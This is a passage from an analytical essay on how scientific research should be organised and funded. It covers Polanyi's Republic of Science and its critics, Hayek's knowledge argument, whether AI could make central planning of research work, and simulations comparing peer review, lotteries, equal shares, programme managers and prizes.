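The Manchester appointments are even weaker evidence. They come from one department, and Polanyi chose them because they went well. Hiring the most eminent candidate will spread researchers across a field only if eminent people are already spread across it, and Darwin's complaint was that fashion prevented this. The rule also cannot help a subject that nobody works on. In the earlier example of a method that needs a critical mass, all sixty researchers stayed on method A, so nobody could have become eminent for work on B, and a university that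 followed Polanyi's rule would have hired another specialist in A.

Polanyi gave another example of failed planning. In 1946 the heads of the British universities asked the government for more guidance and for official surveys of every main field. He never heard anyone at Manchester mention their memorandum, and he learned of it from an article. Universities continued to compete for staff as before, but he observed that they were also competing more and more for the Treasury's approval, and that the outcome largely determined the framework within which they could operate. This observation is hard to reconcile with his view that the source of the money need not matter.

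Polanyi used another example to argue against steering science toward useful ends. In January 1945 he and the philosopher Bertrand Russell appeared on a BBC programme, where someone asked them what technical uses Einstein's theory of relativity might have. Neither could think of any. Within months the atomic bomb had exploded, releasing energy in accordance with Einstein's equation. Einstein could not have foreseen this when he began, because a dozen or more other major discoveries had to come first.

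The story is good evidence that nobody can choose fundamental problems by forecasting their uses forty years ahead. But much directed research has a shorter horizon, as when a company wants a dye that does not fade. Polanyi left industrial and government laboratories out of his account, so his essay offers no evidence that directing such work fails. He also allowed that in an emergency all scientists might willingly apply their gifts to public tasks. He did not concede that anyone could order them to, but he did accept that scientists can sometimes work toward an aim from outside science, which he elsewhere called impossible.

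### How far the puzzle resembles science

Polanyi claimed that scientists' free choice of problems "assures the most efficient possible organization of scientific progress". He said this holds so long as each scientist makes a contribution that nobody could improve on except by abandoning their own problem, which would be an overall loss to science. But whether abandoning a problem would be a loss is the point in dispute. In the earlier example of sixty credit-seekers, anyone who left the crowded method would have helped the field.

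Economists can show that an idealized market is efficient because each buyer pays a price that reflects what the goods are worth to others. Polanyi could not apply this proof to science, because a researcher who joins a crowded problem does not compensate the colleagues whose chance of credit falls. *On playing the economics trump card in the philosophy of science* (1997) criticizes the comparison with markets more harshly, describing an initially plausible argument that ended up as "crude propaganda" for giving science uniquely privileged support.

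A defender of Polanyi can answer that his scientists follow their own excitement and disagree about what is promising, so they should spread out more than the credit-seekers in the model. This is a reason to expect a good distribution of researchers, but it does not prove that no better one exists.

Polanyi's puzzle analogy is most convincing against a supervisor who decides where every piece goes. It is much less convincing against someone who notices that all the helpers are working on the castle and offers two of them extra pay to start on the sky. Those two would still choose their own pieces and watch what the others did, and Polanyi's argument gives no reason to think that this would paralyse the group. Most modern steering of research is closer to offering extra pay than to placing every piece.

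A puzzle also has one solution, and everyone can see whether two pieces fit, whereas scientists often cannot tell whether a result belongs. Rayleigh's paper looked sound, but physicists set it aside because it clashed with the rest of what they knew. They were probably right, but a community with mistaken beliefs would reject a correct result in the same way. The philosopher Imre Lakatos, whose criticism Hartl summarizes, objected that scientists can agree while their field degenerates. If the only test is the judgement of the scientists themselves, it is hard to tell progress from a change of opinion. Mutual adjustment therefore works best where experiments can settle disputes, and in a field without such tests it may only spread errors more quickly.

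Scientists also learn what others are doing later than helpers at a jigsaw puzzle do. The helpers can see a neighbour reach for a piece, so two of them seldom waste more than a second on the same one. Scientists adjust to published results, so two laboratories may work on the same problem for three years before either learns of the other. The delay is longer if researchers hide partial results or an employer forbids publication. Polanyi recognized this dependence on publication and named unhindered publicity of results as one of the two conditions for spontaneous coordination, along with the independence of mature scientists. His case for leaving researchers alone is weaker where either condition is missing.

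Fehér doubts that Polanyi's puzzle settles how to organize science. The helpers in it are equals with no one in charge, but Polanyi also approved of a hierarchy in which masters train and supervise apprentices. If science can work with that much hierarchy, the nature of the task alone cannot rule out direction. She also notes that most of his arguments count only against direct, deliberate state intervention, although he sometimes wrote as if they covered every kind of social influence. She grants that he was right about the threat from totalitarian governments and about science's need for freedom from coercion.

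Soviet science is the hardest case for Polanyi's claim that central direction stops progress, because it did well in several fields. According to Hartl, Polanyi replied that detailed plans for laboratories existed only on paper, and that most Soviet mathematicians, physicists and chemists worked to the same standards as their Western colleagues. Hartl finds this reply unsatisfying because it answers an objection by repeating the theory. If every success under planning counts as a success of free choice, no Soviet achievement could count against Polanyi. His explanation may still be true, but testing it would require comparing institutes that followed their plans with institutes that ignored them.

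### Who should control science?

Other critics accept that scientists can coordinate themselves but question whether they should govern themselves. In *Science in a Democratic Republic*, Jarvie (2001) criticizes Polanyi and the philosopher Karl Popper. Both held up science as a model republic, and Jarvie thinks this republic fails to meet the political ideals of either man. In his reading, Polanyi's republic is hierarchical and bound by tradition, and it demands exemption from outside scrutiny. He argues that both men played down how much science depends on the wider society and how much it can disrupt that society, and that they failed to consider that science might benefit from democratic criticism and control, or even need them in the long run.

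Polanyi would have accepted much of the description. He wrote that academic science must be "exterritorial", meaning outside the jurisdiction of the society around it, and that the popular will has no part in the pursuit of excellence. He argued that outsiders lack the competence to tell which problem in physics is ready to be solved. He also thought universities should openly ask voters for money, and expected voters to support discovery for its own sake, as they had shown interest in new work in astronomy.

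That defence answers only part of the criticism. Citizens may be poor judges of which experiment to do next, but physicists have no special competence to decide how much a country should spend on physics or what risks it should accept. *Science and Politics* treats control of public research money as a proper task for politicians, and says they can legitimately ban some areas of research, such as work on chemical weapons. It also warns that political power can threaten inquiry. A defender of Polanyi can accept all this and still insist that scientists choose the problems within those limits. This position keeps Polanyi's account of how scientists coordinate, but gives up his view that steering science toward any purpose other than its own deflects it from advancing.

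The sociologist Edward Shils requested Polanyi's essay for the first issue of *Minerva*, a journal Shils founded in 1962 under the Congress for Cultural Freedom, an anti-communist association of intellectuals. In 1967 the press revealed that the CIA had secretly funded the Congress. Aronova recounts this and cites the historian Mary Jo Nye, who traces Polanyi's views to his years as a chemist at the Kaiser Wilhelm institutes in Berlin, where the state supported research without restricting it. Thorpe argues that Polanyi's philosophy of science and his economics both served to defend "bourgeois liberal order", and that his mixture of free markets and traditional authority seemed plausible because people in postwar Britain still deferred to their superiors. Turner (2018), in *The Political Philosophy of Science in Historical Perspective*, thinks Polanyi's picture of science was idealized even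 when he wrote it.

None of this refutes the argument about the puzzle. Polanyi had held these views for decades before the essay, and a theory can be correct whatever its sponsor hoped to gain. Nye's point even helps Polanyi's case a little, because it means he had seen a government pay for research without controlling it. Thorpe's point matters more, because if the arrangement depends on a public that pays without asking questions, it may not survive where the public expects an account of the money. Pielke (2026), in *The New Republic of Science*, notes that admirers now treat the essay as a utopian vision to work toward.

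Polanyi's contemporaries had a more practical objection. Shils liked to stage debates between opposing papers, and he recruited Alvin Weinberg, director of the Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, to oppose Polanyi. Weinberg wanted to confine what he called Big Science, research that needs enormous machines and budgets, to a few national laboratories so that it would not spread to the universities. He also asked how a democracy should divide the money for it. By Aronova's account, the philosopher Stephen Toulmin reviewed the exchange in 1964 and thought Polanyi's republic was perhaps out of date, because science could no longer stand apart from the rest of the community.

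Polanyi's puzzle comparison fits Weinberg's machines less well, because a single step can cost more than all the helpers could raise. Ten chemists can try ten reactions and learn from each other's results, but physicists who want ten different accelerators may get one. Someone has to choose which to build before there are any results to adjust to. Polanyi would leave that choice to scientific opinion, which in practice means a committee with one budget. The physicists whose accelerator it rejects must join another project or change their subject.

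## What does Hayek's argument about knowledge show for research?

How well a committee chooses between two accelerators depends on what it knows. The most influential argument about what such a body can know is in Hayek's *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). Hayek was writing about whole economies and said little about research, so it isn't obvious which parts of his argument apply to it.

### Knowledge of time and place

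Hayek began with a planner much like Kitcher's. If someone knew all the relevant facts about an economy, including what people wanted and what resources they had, the remaining problem would be "purely one of logic". The planner would use each resource so that moving a little of it elsewhere would gain nothing, which is also how the ideal planner divides 60 researchers between two methods. Hayek objected that no one person ever has all these facts. Different people hold pieces of them that often contradict each other, and an economist who assumes somebody has already collected the pieces has skipped the hard part.

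Much of this knowledge is ordinary. Hayek's examples include a shipper who makes a living by filling half-empty tramp steamers, an estate agent who knows which opportunities are open this week, and anyone who notices an idle machine. He called it knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place, and distinguished it from scientific knowledge of general rules. A central office cannot gather it as statistics, because statistics lump together things that differ in location or quality, and those differences may matter for a particular decision. Such knowledge also goes out of date quickly. Hayek therefore wanted to leave decisions to the "man on the spot".

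That person still needs to know how their choices affect everyone else, and Hayek thought prices supplied this information. Suppose a tin mine closes, or someone finds a new use for tin. The price rises, and people who use tin begin to use less. Some switch to substitutes, whose prices then rise too. Hardly any of them know what happened to the tin, and they don't need to. Hayek compared the price system to a telecommunications network that sends each person only the little information they need. He claimed only that people move in the right direction without anyone ordering them to, not that the adjustment is perfect.

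Supporters of planned research can quote one passage of the essay in their favour. Hayek admitted that, for scientific knowledge, a body of suitably chosen experts may be best able to draw on the best knowledge available, although someone still has to choose the experts. If research used only scientific knowledge, his argument would hardly apply to it.

But researchers also use knowledge of particular circumstances when they choose a project. One knows that a published protocol fails unless a particular technician runs it, or that a new student is gifted at building apparatus. Another has heard that three groups tried the obvious experiment and never published because it failed. This knowledge is as local and short-lived as the shipper's, so the first half of Hayek's argument applies well to research.

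### Credit in place of prices

The second half of the argument applies poorly to research, because credit is a much worse signal than a price. The price of tin can rise on the day a mine closes, but peers reward a result only after publication, perhaps years after the researcher chose the problem. Credit is also coarse. It shows which finished work peers admired, but not how many people are working on a method now, which a researcher has to find out by asking around. And it measures what other researchers value, which can be far from what a result is worth to everyone else. Even a prompt and precise signal would not stop crowding, since the credit-seekers in the earlier example crowded even though they knew both methods' chances and how many people were on each.

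One could try to make credit more like a price by offering separate rewards for neglected questions, replications and well-documented failures. *Duality between Knowledge Centralization and Market Completeness?*, a short note that calls its own idea "seriously underbaked", suggests why this could become burdensome. Standard economic theory guarantees an equilibrium only if there is a market for every contingency, which would require people to follow an enormous number of prices. The note conjectures a trade-off between the difficulty of collecting knowledge in one place and the burden of taking part in so many markets. It adds that an incomplete set of markets might still do better than an under-informed planner.

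### When the planner is wrong

The 60-person example can show how under-informed the planner has to be. Method A still has a 0.7 chance of being the one that can succeed, and B has a 0.3 chance, but the people deciding may now believe different probabilities.

| Who decides | Believed chance that A is right | On A | On B | Field's actual chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 0.7 (correct) | 38 | 22 | 0.795 |
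| Planner | 0.5 | 30 | 30 | 0.777 |
| Planner | 0.9 | 52 | 8 | 0.747 |
| Planner | 0.95 | 59 | 1 | 0.678 |
| Credit-seekers | 0.7 (correct) | 52 | 8 | 0.747 |
| Credit-seekers | 0.9 | 60 | 0 | 0.665 |

A planner who badly overrates A, with a belief of 0.9, assigns people exactly as fully informed credit-seekers would assign themselves. At 0.95, the planner does much worse than they do. Underrating A does surprisingly little harm. A planner who knows nothing and splits the field evenly beats informed credit-seekers by three percentage points, and the planner's advantage disappears only when their belief about A falls to about 0.38, at which point they favour B.

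Mistaken estimates do more harm under competition for credit when researchers share them. If they all put method A's chance of success above about 0.755, no one works on method B. At a shared estimate of 0.9, the field does worse than it would under a planner with the same belief. Funders usually learn about a field by consulting its leading researchers, so they can pick up the same mistake. A planner who does will still hedge more than the researchers would.

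Credit-seekers can do better than an equally mistaken planner by luck. If everyone believes 0.6, the planner assigns 34 people to A, while 41 credit-seekers choose it, and their crowding happens to correct the error (0.794 for the credit-seekers against 0.790 for the planner). Otherwise, competition does better in this example only when researchers know something the planner does not.

Researchers often know something that a planner doesn't, and it need not be a probability. Suppose there is a third method, C, which every researcher knows to be hopeless and ignores. A planner who cannot tell the three methods apart puts 20 people on each, and the chance of success is 0.632, lower than if everyone had worked on A. So the even split between A and B worked well only because someone had already ruled out hopeless methods like C.

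Researchers also know their own talents. In the earlier case with two methods and correct probabilities, suppose that 22 of the 60 researchers have a talent for B that makes each of them worth two ordinary people on it. A planner who knows how many people have the talent, but not who they are, does best by sending 21 people to B at random. About eight of them will have the talent, and the field succeeds about 83 per cent of the time. If researchers instead choose for themselves in pursuit of credit, 17 talented people choose B, everyone else chooses A, and the success rate rises to 86 per cent, almost as high as if the planner had known who had the talent.

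These numbers are illustrative, but they suggest that a funder with a rough idea of the odds can improve on crowding. They also suggest that not knowing which approaches have already failed, or who is good at what, can do more harm than the crowding did.

### Why the planner cannot simply ask

In the last example, the planner could not solve the problem by asking researchers what they know. A planner who identified the people with a talent for B would put 19 of them on B, where each would have a 1.3 per cent chance of the prize, compared with about 1.5 per cent on A. Admitting to the talent would therefore reduce a researcher's chance of credit, so the best answer for their career would be to deny having it.

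Applicants also slant their reports in more familiar ways, such as by describing their own method as close to a breakthrough. Economists study this as "cheap talk", meaning messages that are free to send and that the listener cannot check. The listener expects exaggeration and discounts every report, which hurts honest applicants too.

In *When Does Coordination Require Centralization?*, Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek (2008) modeled how this affects an organization. A company has two divisions, and each manager privately knows the local conditions. Each division's decision should suit those conditions but also be close to the other division's decision, as when two regional branches could save money by selling similar products. The managers care more about their own division than the other. Either they report to headquarters, which makes both decisions for the good of the whole company, or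 they talk to each other and each makes their own decision.

Managers exaggerate under both arrangements. Suppose a manager gives his own division three times as much weight as the other, and his local conditions are 10 on some scale. When coordination matters as much as local fit, he would like headquarters to believe they are 12.9. When coordination matters ten times as much, he would like headquarters to believe they are 14.7, because he expects it to impose a compromise and wants to pull that compromise his way. When he is talking to the other manager instead, the number he would like believed falls from 17.4 to 15.3 as coordination becomes more important, because both managers now want to avoid a clash.

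In the model, headquarters always gets better information from the managers than they give each other, but this advantage shrinks as coordination becomes more important. When the two divisions are alike and the managers' interests are close enough, it is better to let the managers decide, however much coordination matters. This is a strong result because headquarters in the model has no biases, and actual planners do.

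The result applies to only part of research planning. The managers in the model are trying to make their decisions alike, as two laboratories do when they agree on a common test or data format. The model does not cover a planner who wants researchers to make different choices, such as having some of them use method B. Alonso and colleagues describe an earlier model by Patrick Bolton and Joseph Farrell in which companies decide separately whether to enter a market. Decentralization tends to select the low-cost company, but it also causes delay and duplication. That is closer to the trade-off in research, although researchers can communicate and Bolton and Farrell's companies cannot.

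Managers can also share information without giving up control over decisions. In 1923 Alfred Sloan of General Motors set up a committee where engineers from the company's divisions exchanged ideas, while each division's manager kept full control of that division's work. A funder can do something similar by paying for a workshop where research groups compare failed experiments. Participants have less reason to slant their accounts if nobody in the room is about to move them to other work.

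### The right to decide and the ability to decide

A funder may have the right to choose topics without being the one who decides. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In one of their examples, a thesis adviser can reject any topic a student suggests, but an adviser who knows much less about the options than the student will usually approve the suggestion.

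In Aghion and Tirole's model, a principal and an agent face several projects that look the same until someone investigates. Some are bad enough that neither would pick one blindly. The more effort either of them spends investigating, the more likely they are to learn what the projects are worth. If the principal finds out, she chooses her own favourite. If she doesn't, she approves the agent's recommendation, because he has ruled out the worst projects and their interests partly overlap. If a programme officer has time to investigate only one proposal in five, the applicants effectively decide the rest, regardless of the funder's official strategy. Aghion and Tirole also expect the agent to effectively decide when a decision is urgent or when several superiors have to agree before anyone can intervene.

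An agent has less reason to investigate if he expects the principal to know enough to overrule him. Let E be the chance that the principal becomes informed, b what the agent gains from his favourite project, and β the fraction of b that he can expect from hers. If she has formal authority, finding his favourite is worth (1 − E)b to him, since it matters only when she knows nothing. If she gives up the right to overrule him, it is worth (1 − βE)b.

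If β is one half and the principal becomes informed 80 per cent of the time, the agent's reward for investigating is 0.2b when she can overrule him and 0.6b when she cannot. If she becomes informed only 20 per cent of the time, the rewards are 0.8b and 0.9b, so delegating changes little. A promise of independence therefore increases initiative most when the person making it could have interfered competently. A distant foundation gains less by promising to leave researchers alone, because they hardly expected it to interfere.

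Delegation also reduces the principal's control, which matters more the further her interests are from the agent's. When their interests are close, the agent may tell a principal with formal authority more than he would tell one without it. When they are far apart, he tells her less, because he fears what she will do with the information. The model takes the amount of agreement as fixed, although recruitment and training can change it. A funder that hires or supports people who already share its aims has less need to direct them.

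### Can AI bring the knowledge to the centre?

All of this assumes that local knowledge is hard to move. Economists have recently begun to argue about whether AI will change that. Acemoglu (2023), in *Would AI-Enabled Communism Work?*, raised the possibility that Hayek was right about decentralization but that AI has changed the situation. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) give the fullest version of the argument in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, which considers AI that can do all the cognitive work people do.

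They model a headquarters and several local managers, such as a café chain and the people who run its cafés. If a manager's knowledge cannot leave their head, the manager should own the café, because ownership gives them a reason to keep learning what the neighbourhood wants. This is Hayek's conclusion in the language of property rights. Sensors, transcripts and machine learning may turn that knowledge into something headquarters can copy. Headquarters then does better than the managers if

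λ > (N/C)(1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

where N is the number of managers, C is how many cafés headquarters can keep track of, λ is how much joint direction multiplies the value of a manager's effort, and α is the share of that value a manager could achieve alone. Take ten managers and an α of 0.2. If headquarters can follow only two cafés, joint direction has to multiply the value of effort by more than 6.2. If it can follow all ten, 1.24 is enough. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so central control may also win below it.

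AI helps by making knowledge transferable and by raising C. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's evidence comes mainly from retail. In the 1980s the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies used software to tell each store when to mix dough and hand out free samples. Walmart linked its stores by satellite and moved stock decisions from store managers to central staff. The four largest US retailers' share of sales rose from under 15 per cent in the 1970s to over 40 per cent.

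Cookie stores are a poor guide to research. A store bakes every day and learns by evening whether it baked too much, so headquarters can collect thousands of comparable cases, but nobody has thousands of comparable attempts to explain a disease. Researchers can also often get most of the value of their work without joint direction, and if α is 1, the threshold in the same example is 2.2 even when headquarters can follow everyone. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge that AI does worse on rare cases with little data, and that local decisions may be better in periods of innovation or uncertainty, conditions that nearly always hold in research.

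Other economists dispute the direction of the effect. Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, points out that people at headquarters often hold the tacit knowledge, which is knowledge they use but can't spell out. Head office staff at a café chain understand marketing and supply, while much of the local work follows a manual. AI could give the café owner those skills and make the head office less necessary. In research, a small group would be able to do analysis that used to need a large laboratory. Fewer people would also depend on whoever owns the laboratory, provided the AI itself is widely available.

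Hayek's defenders make the deeper objection that AI cannot make central planning work. Boettke and Giguère's *Markets and Machines* places AI in a long line of tools, from scientific management to cybernetics, that people expected to make planning work. Martinelli's *An Agent-Based Approach to the Limits of Economic Planning* (2024) argues that abolishing the market also abolishes entrepreneurs, whose initiative no AI planner can reproduce. According to a newspaper report quoted by DBx (2026), a blogger at Café Hayek, the AI company Thinking Machines said in July 2026 that central planning fails, however intelligent the planner is, because productive knowledge is tacit, local and fleeting.

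Cosmos Institute's *AI won’t fix central planning* adds that some knowledge does not exist until somebody acts. Sony's market research found no demand for a tape player that could not record, but co-founder Akio Morita launched the Walkman anyway. On this view, even a planner with all the data available in 1979 would not have known that people would buy it.

Hayek's argument clearly applies to research, where nobody knows whether a new method works until someone tries it. But this is a reason to try things, and a planner can fund a trial as easily as a researcher can choose to run one. The argument favours free choice only if researchers will try things no planner would think of or approve. That is plausible, and the Walkman fits it, but one success picked in hindsight doesn't show how many similar hunches failed.

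A reader who commented on the Cosmos Institute essay thought it set the bar too high, since planning might improve tenfold without becoming perfect. That seems right for research. In the 60-person example, a funder needs to know only which methods might work, roughly how likely each is to succeed, and how many people are working on it, rather than everything the scientists know. An AI system that reads every paper and grant abstract could already do much of the counting.

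Failed experiments and private doubts are harder to collect because they are seldom written down. A company can require its staff to record them and could have software read the records, so it has better access to them than a foundation does. But researchers who expect their notes to decide whether they keep their project still have a reason to write hopeful ones. Even if software reads every note, the notes will mostly contain what the researchers wanted the company to see.

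## Which funding rules work when the funder cannot tell what will succeed?

A funder still has to spend the budget when everyone's reports are hopeful. Kitcher's ideal planner assigns people to methods, but most funders only choose among the proposals they receive, so the practical question is which rule for choosing works best.

The usual rule is peer review, in which other scientists score the proposals and the funder pays for those with the best scores. Reviewers' scores can differ enough to change which proposals win. *Is Lottery a Better Way of Resource Distribution Than Baseline Funding?* (Sakamoto 2023) cites a reanalysis of scores at Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council, which resampled the reviewers' original scores to simulate 1,000 panel decisions on each proposal. Of the 620 proposals that the council had funded, only 255 won every time. This is a strict test,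 because a proposal that won 990 times would fail it, but the result suggests that luck already decides many grants.

### Research as a landscape

Philosophers have compared funding rules using computer simulations of scientific fields. The method comes from *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Weisberg and Muldoon 2009), which models a research topic as a landscape. Each point is one approach to the topic, a combination of question, instruments, way of analysing data and background theory. Similar approaches lie close together, and the height of a point is the significance of what a scientist would learn by taking that approach. Scientists in this model explore thousands of approaches without knowing which are most significant, and they keep exploring after a discovery, whereas Kitcher's chemists chose between two known methods in a race that ended with one discovery.

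Weisberg and Muldoon simulated scientists exploring a map of 101 by 101 points with two hills. Some climbed towards higher ground and ignored everyone else. Ten of these found both summits in 95 runs out of 100, though they sometimes took a very long time. Others, the "followers", preferred points that had already been explored. Ten followers never found both summits, and 200 followers did so in only 12 per cent of runs. "Mavericks", who avoided explored points, did far better than either group. In mixed groups, mavericks also led the followers to discover more.

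Exploration used no resources in these simulations, which makes the mavericks look better than they should. Sakamoto reports that later critics found problems in the model and its programming, and that credit is unlikely to maintain a stable mixture of mavericks and followers in a real field. If researchers won't sort themselves into a good mixture, perhaps a funder can create one by choosing whom to fund.

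### A funder who sees part of the map

Shahar Avin's *Centralised Funding and Epistemic Exploration* (2019) added a funder to the landscape. His maps have one researcher for every 200 possible projects. Researchers work on a project for two to seven years and then propose the most significant project next to it. Each year the people whose grants have ended compete with newcomers, who propose projects at random points on the map. About one applicant in five wins a grant, and the rest leave the field. After 50 simulated years, Avin added up the significance of every completed project.

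The funder in these simulations knows the exact value of any project within two steps of one already started, and nothing about the rest. Avin based this distance partly on a study of real reviewers, who gave the highest scores to proposals in which about half of the key terms were new to the literature. Scores fell sharply when more than 70 per cent were new. Each project reveals 21 points on the landscape, including its own, so the funder can judge roughly a tenth of it at the start.

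Avin compared five rules:

| Rule | How the funder chooses | Result on large maps |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect foresight | Takes the most significant projects anywhere on the map | Best when only completed projects lose value; otherwise about level with the lottery |
| Past success (Avin's version of peer review) | Takes the most significant projects that it can see | Well below the lottery |
| Past funding | Renews the original researchers and admits nobody else | Well below the lottery |
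| Lottery | Draws winners at random | Far better than past success or past funding |
| Peer review with a lottery | Spends half the money by past success and draws lots for the other half among projects it cannot see | About level with perfect foresight |

The value of projects changes as research proceeds. A completed project is worth nothing to the next person who tries it. In most of the simulations, a major discovery also lowers the value of similar projects, because they are no longer novel, and creates a new hill of valuable projects elsewhere on the map. The choice of funding rule made a large difference on maps of 100 by 100 points or more.

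*Centralised Funding and the Division of Cognitive Labour*, an earlier version of the study, explains why the lottery does well. On a map of 500 by 500 points, new hills usually appear where the funder cannot see them, and only the lottery funds the newcomers who happen to land nearby. On a map of 50 by 50, the funder sees a larger share of the map, and the lottery does slightly worse than the rules that use history. In that version, larger maps also had fewer researchers per possible project. In the later version, Avin kept the ratio at one researcher to 200 possible projects for every map size, so a shortage of researchers cannot explain the effect of size there.

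Avin's benchmark, a funder who knows the value of every project, does no better than one who draws lots. The likely reason is that this funder picks the highest-value projects one by one and ignores where other researchers are already working. Several winners can end up on the same hill, and the first breakthrough there lowers the value of what the others are doing. Kitcher's planner would instead consider how much each extra project adds. Avin's benchmark is therefore weaker than the ideal planner, and a lottery can match it and still be some way from the best possible division of effort.

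The lottery succeeds mostly because of the newcomers, who are its only way to reach new ground. A researcher whose grant ends has about one chance in five of winning another, so with five-year grants the average stay in the field is little more than six years. Losing experienced people does no harm in the model, because Avin assumed that all researchers are equally able and that every project finishes successfully. In a real field, a lottery open to everyone would also fund people who can't do the work. Polanyi wanted reviewers to keep out cranks, but there is almost no need for this in the model.

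Past success is a better guide if some people are consistently more productive than others. In *Theoretical research without projects*, Navascués and Budroni (2019) suggest funding theorists according to their recent output, without asking for proposals. They prove that, under some assumptions about productivity, some of their rules come close to maximizing a community's total output after many rounds of grants. This doesn't contradict Avin, in whose model a good record shows only that someone worked on a valuable project, and finishing that project has used up its value.

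The lottery's advantage also depends on how far reviewers can see. On a map of 150 by 150 points, the lottery beat peer review when reviewers could judge projects two or three steps away. When they could judge projects four or five steps away, the mixture of peer review and lottery still beat peer review alone. Avin cautions against basing policy directly on one idealized model. The mixture is the most defensible of his rules because it uses what reviewers know and requires only a rough idea of where their knowledge ends.

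### Lotteries and equal shares

Some funders have tried lotteries. New Zealand's Health Research Council was the first, in 2013, and it screens out unsuitable proposals before the draw. A lottery avoids reviewers' bias against unusual ideas. Sakamoto cites a survey which found that applicants spent as long on their proposals as before, although a lottery should save them work because they no longer need to polish every detail.

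Baseline funding is an older way to support research without judging it. Universities and governments give every researcher a modest, steady sum. Avin's model leaves this out, and Sakamoto also thought its newcomers were unrealistic. Most new scientists train in an existing laboratory and begin near their supervisor's work, not at random points on the map.

Sakamoto built a model with 20 researchers and 50 units of money per period. Part of the money goes to the five researchers who discovered the most in the previous period. The rest is either divided among five lottery winners or shared equally by all 20. A researcher who gets nothing done for two periods in a row leaves, and a newcomer takes their place. With probability q, the newcomer comes from another discipline and starts at a random point. Otherwise the newcomer starts where a current researcher is working.

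After 50 periods, equal shares had clearly done better than the lottery when q was below 0.2. When q was higher, the lottery was slightly ahead. The reason is survival. Suppose that competition takes 40 per cent of the money, which leaves 30 units for m researchers to share, where m is 5 under the lottery and 20 under equal shares. A researcher on unpromising ground wins nothing in the competition, so the chance that they get nothing done in a period is

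α = 1 − m/20 + (m/20)e^(−30/m)

and they last (1 + α)/α² periods on average. This comes to about 3 periods under the lottery and 25 under equal shares. Somebody who lasts 25 periods may cross a valley and find a new hill. If the lottery removes them after 3, and their replacement comes from a laboratory on a known hill, the field gradually gathers on the hills it already has.

Avin and Sakamoto therefore disagree mainly about where new researchers come from. A young field that recruits from other subjects is closer to Avin's assumption, while an old one that trains its own students is closer to a q of zero. Sakamoto argues that equal shares are safer, since nobody knows q for a given field and the lottery is only slightly better where it does beat equal shares. In both models, it is better to award part of the money competitively.

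Sakamoto's result also depends on small grants being as productive per dollar as large ones. He concedes that a very small sum may not pay for any research. Vaesen and Katzav (2017), in *How much would each researcher receive*, calculated what researchers could buy if funding were divided equally. According to *'Science by consensus' impedes scientific creativity and progress*, they found that researchers could on average keep their present numbers of doctoral students and postdocs. The money left for travel and equipment would be moderate in the UK and considerable in the Netherlands and the United States. These averages obscure the needs of researchers who require expensive equipment, such as a particle detector, and *'Science by consensus'* proposes keeping a competitive fund for very expensive projects.

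If every researcher gets an equal share of the money, the people who know most about each project decide what to do, and the funder only has to decide who counts as a researcher. Universities would then make the important choices when they hire. If they hire people to work on fashionable subjects, equal funding will keep research concentrated on those subjects.

A funder can also choose exceptional people and let them choose their projects. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private US funder of biomedical research, selects scientists with long records of success and encourages them to experiment. *'Science by consensus'* quotes a comparison that found more breakthroughs among these scientists than among holders of grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which are shorter and harder to renew. The Institute starts with unusually successful people, so the comparison is convincing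 only to the extent that it separates the effect of freedom from that of selection.

### Programme managers

Funders can also hire someone who knows more than they do. The US government founded the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, now DARPA) in 1958 to fund defence research, and over the past two decades other parts of the federal government have copied its way of working. Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues (2019) propose in *Funding Breakthrough Research* that the model has two key elements, a flexible administration and programme directors with the authority to design programmes, select projects and actively manage them.

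A director of this kind can back a proposal that most reviewers dislike. She also sees several teams' work before they publish it, including the failures that journals never print, and can move money while a programme is running. This arrangement gives the person who decides more private information than any other discussed here. But the teams know she can stop their funding, so they have a reason to send her good news. Close management may also weaken their initiative, as in Aghion and Tirole's model.

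The greater danger is that every project in a programme depends on one person's guess. In the earlier example of 60 researchers and two methods, a single director who put everyone on method A would give the field a 0.665 chance of success, and one who put everyone on B would give it 0.285. Suppose instead that ten directors each assign six researchers to whichever method they prefer. If seven choose A and three choose B, the chance of success is 0.792, almost equal to the ideal planner's 0.795. The agency has hedged even though each director backed only one method. This works only if the directors disagree, which they may not do if the agency hires them from the same few laboratories.

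ARPA's reputation owes much to successes such as the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. A funder cannot learn from a list of successes how many programmes failed, or what the same money would have produced under peer review.

### Prizes

With a prize, the funder pays only after somebody succeeds. The funder has to describe success in advance and recognize it, but doesn't need to know which method is promising or who is talented, because competitors decide for themselves whether to enter and what to try.

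In 1714 the British Parliament offered up to £20,000 for a way of finding longitude at sea. Many astronomers expected the answer to come from observing the sky, but the clockmaker John Harrison built a clock that kept accurate time on a ship. A committee of astronomers choosing among proposals might well have turned him down. The prize also had faults. Harrison needed advances from the prize's board to keep working, and he spent years disputing whether he had met its terms. He received his last payment in 1773, when he was 80.

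In 2004 DARPA offered $1 million for the driverless vehicle that finished a 142-mile desert course fastest, and none got further than about seven miles. The next year five vehicles completed a similar course, and a Stanford University team won $2 million. Anyone could check the result by seeing which vehicles finished. Most basic research has no such clear test of success, and a funder can't offer a prize for a discovery that nobody has imagined.

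A prize may also fail to spread researchers across methods. In the 60-person example, a cash prize for the answer by any method raises the reward on A and B in the same proportion, so they still divide 52 to 8. The prize can still help by attracting more people. To move people from A to B, the funder would have to offer more for method B, and setting that amount requires the knowledge that a prize was supposed to make unnecessary. Prizes that pay only for the final result also encourage secrecy, as Banerjee and colleagues found for credit, and entrants without savings or a sponsor cannot afford to compete.

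### Letting scientists fund each other

In *An efficient system to fund science*, Bollen, Crandall and colleagues propose letting all scientists decide who gets funded. Every qualified scientist would receive the same base sum each year and have to pass a fixed share of everything they receive to other scientists of their choice. This would save the time now spent on proposals and review panels. In 2015 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) needed 231,000 reviews to judge 49,600 proposals, and the paper cites an estimate that a lead applicant may spend 116 hours on one proposal.

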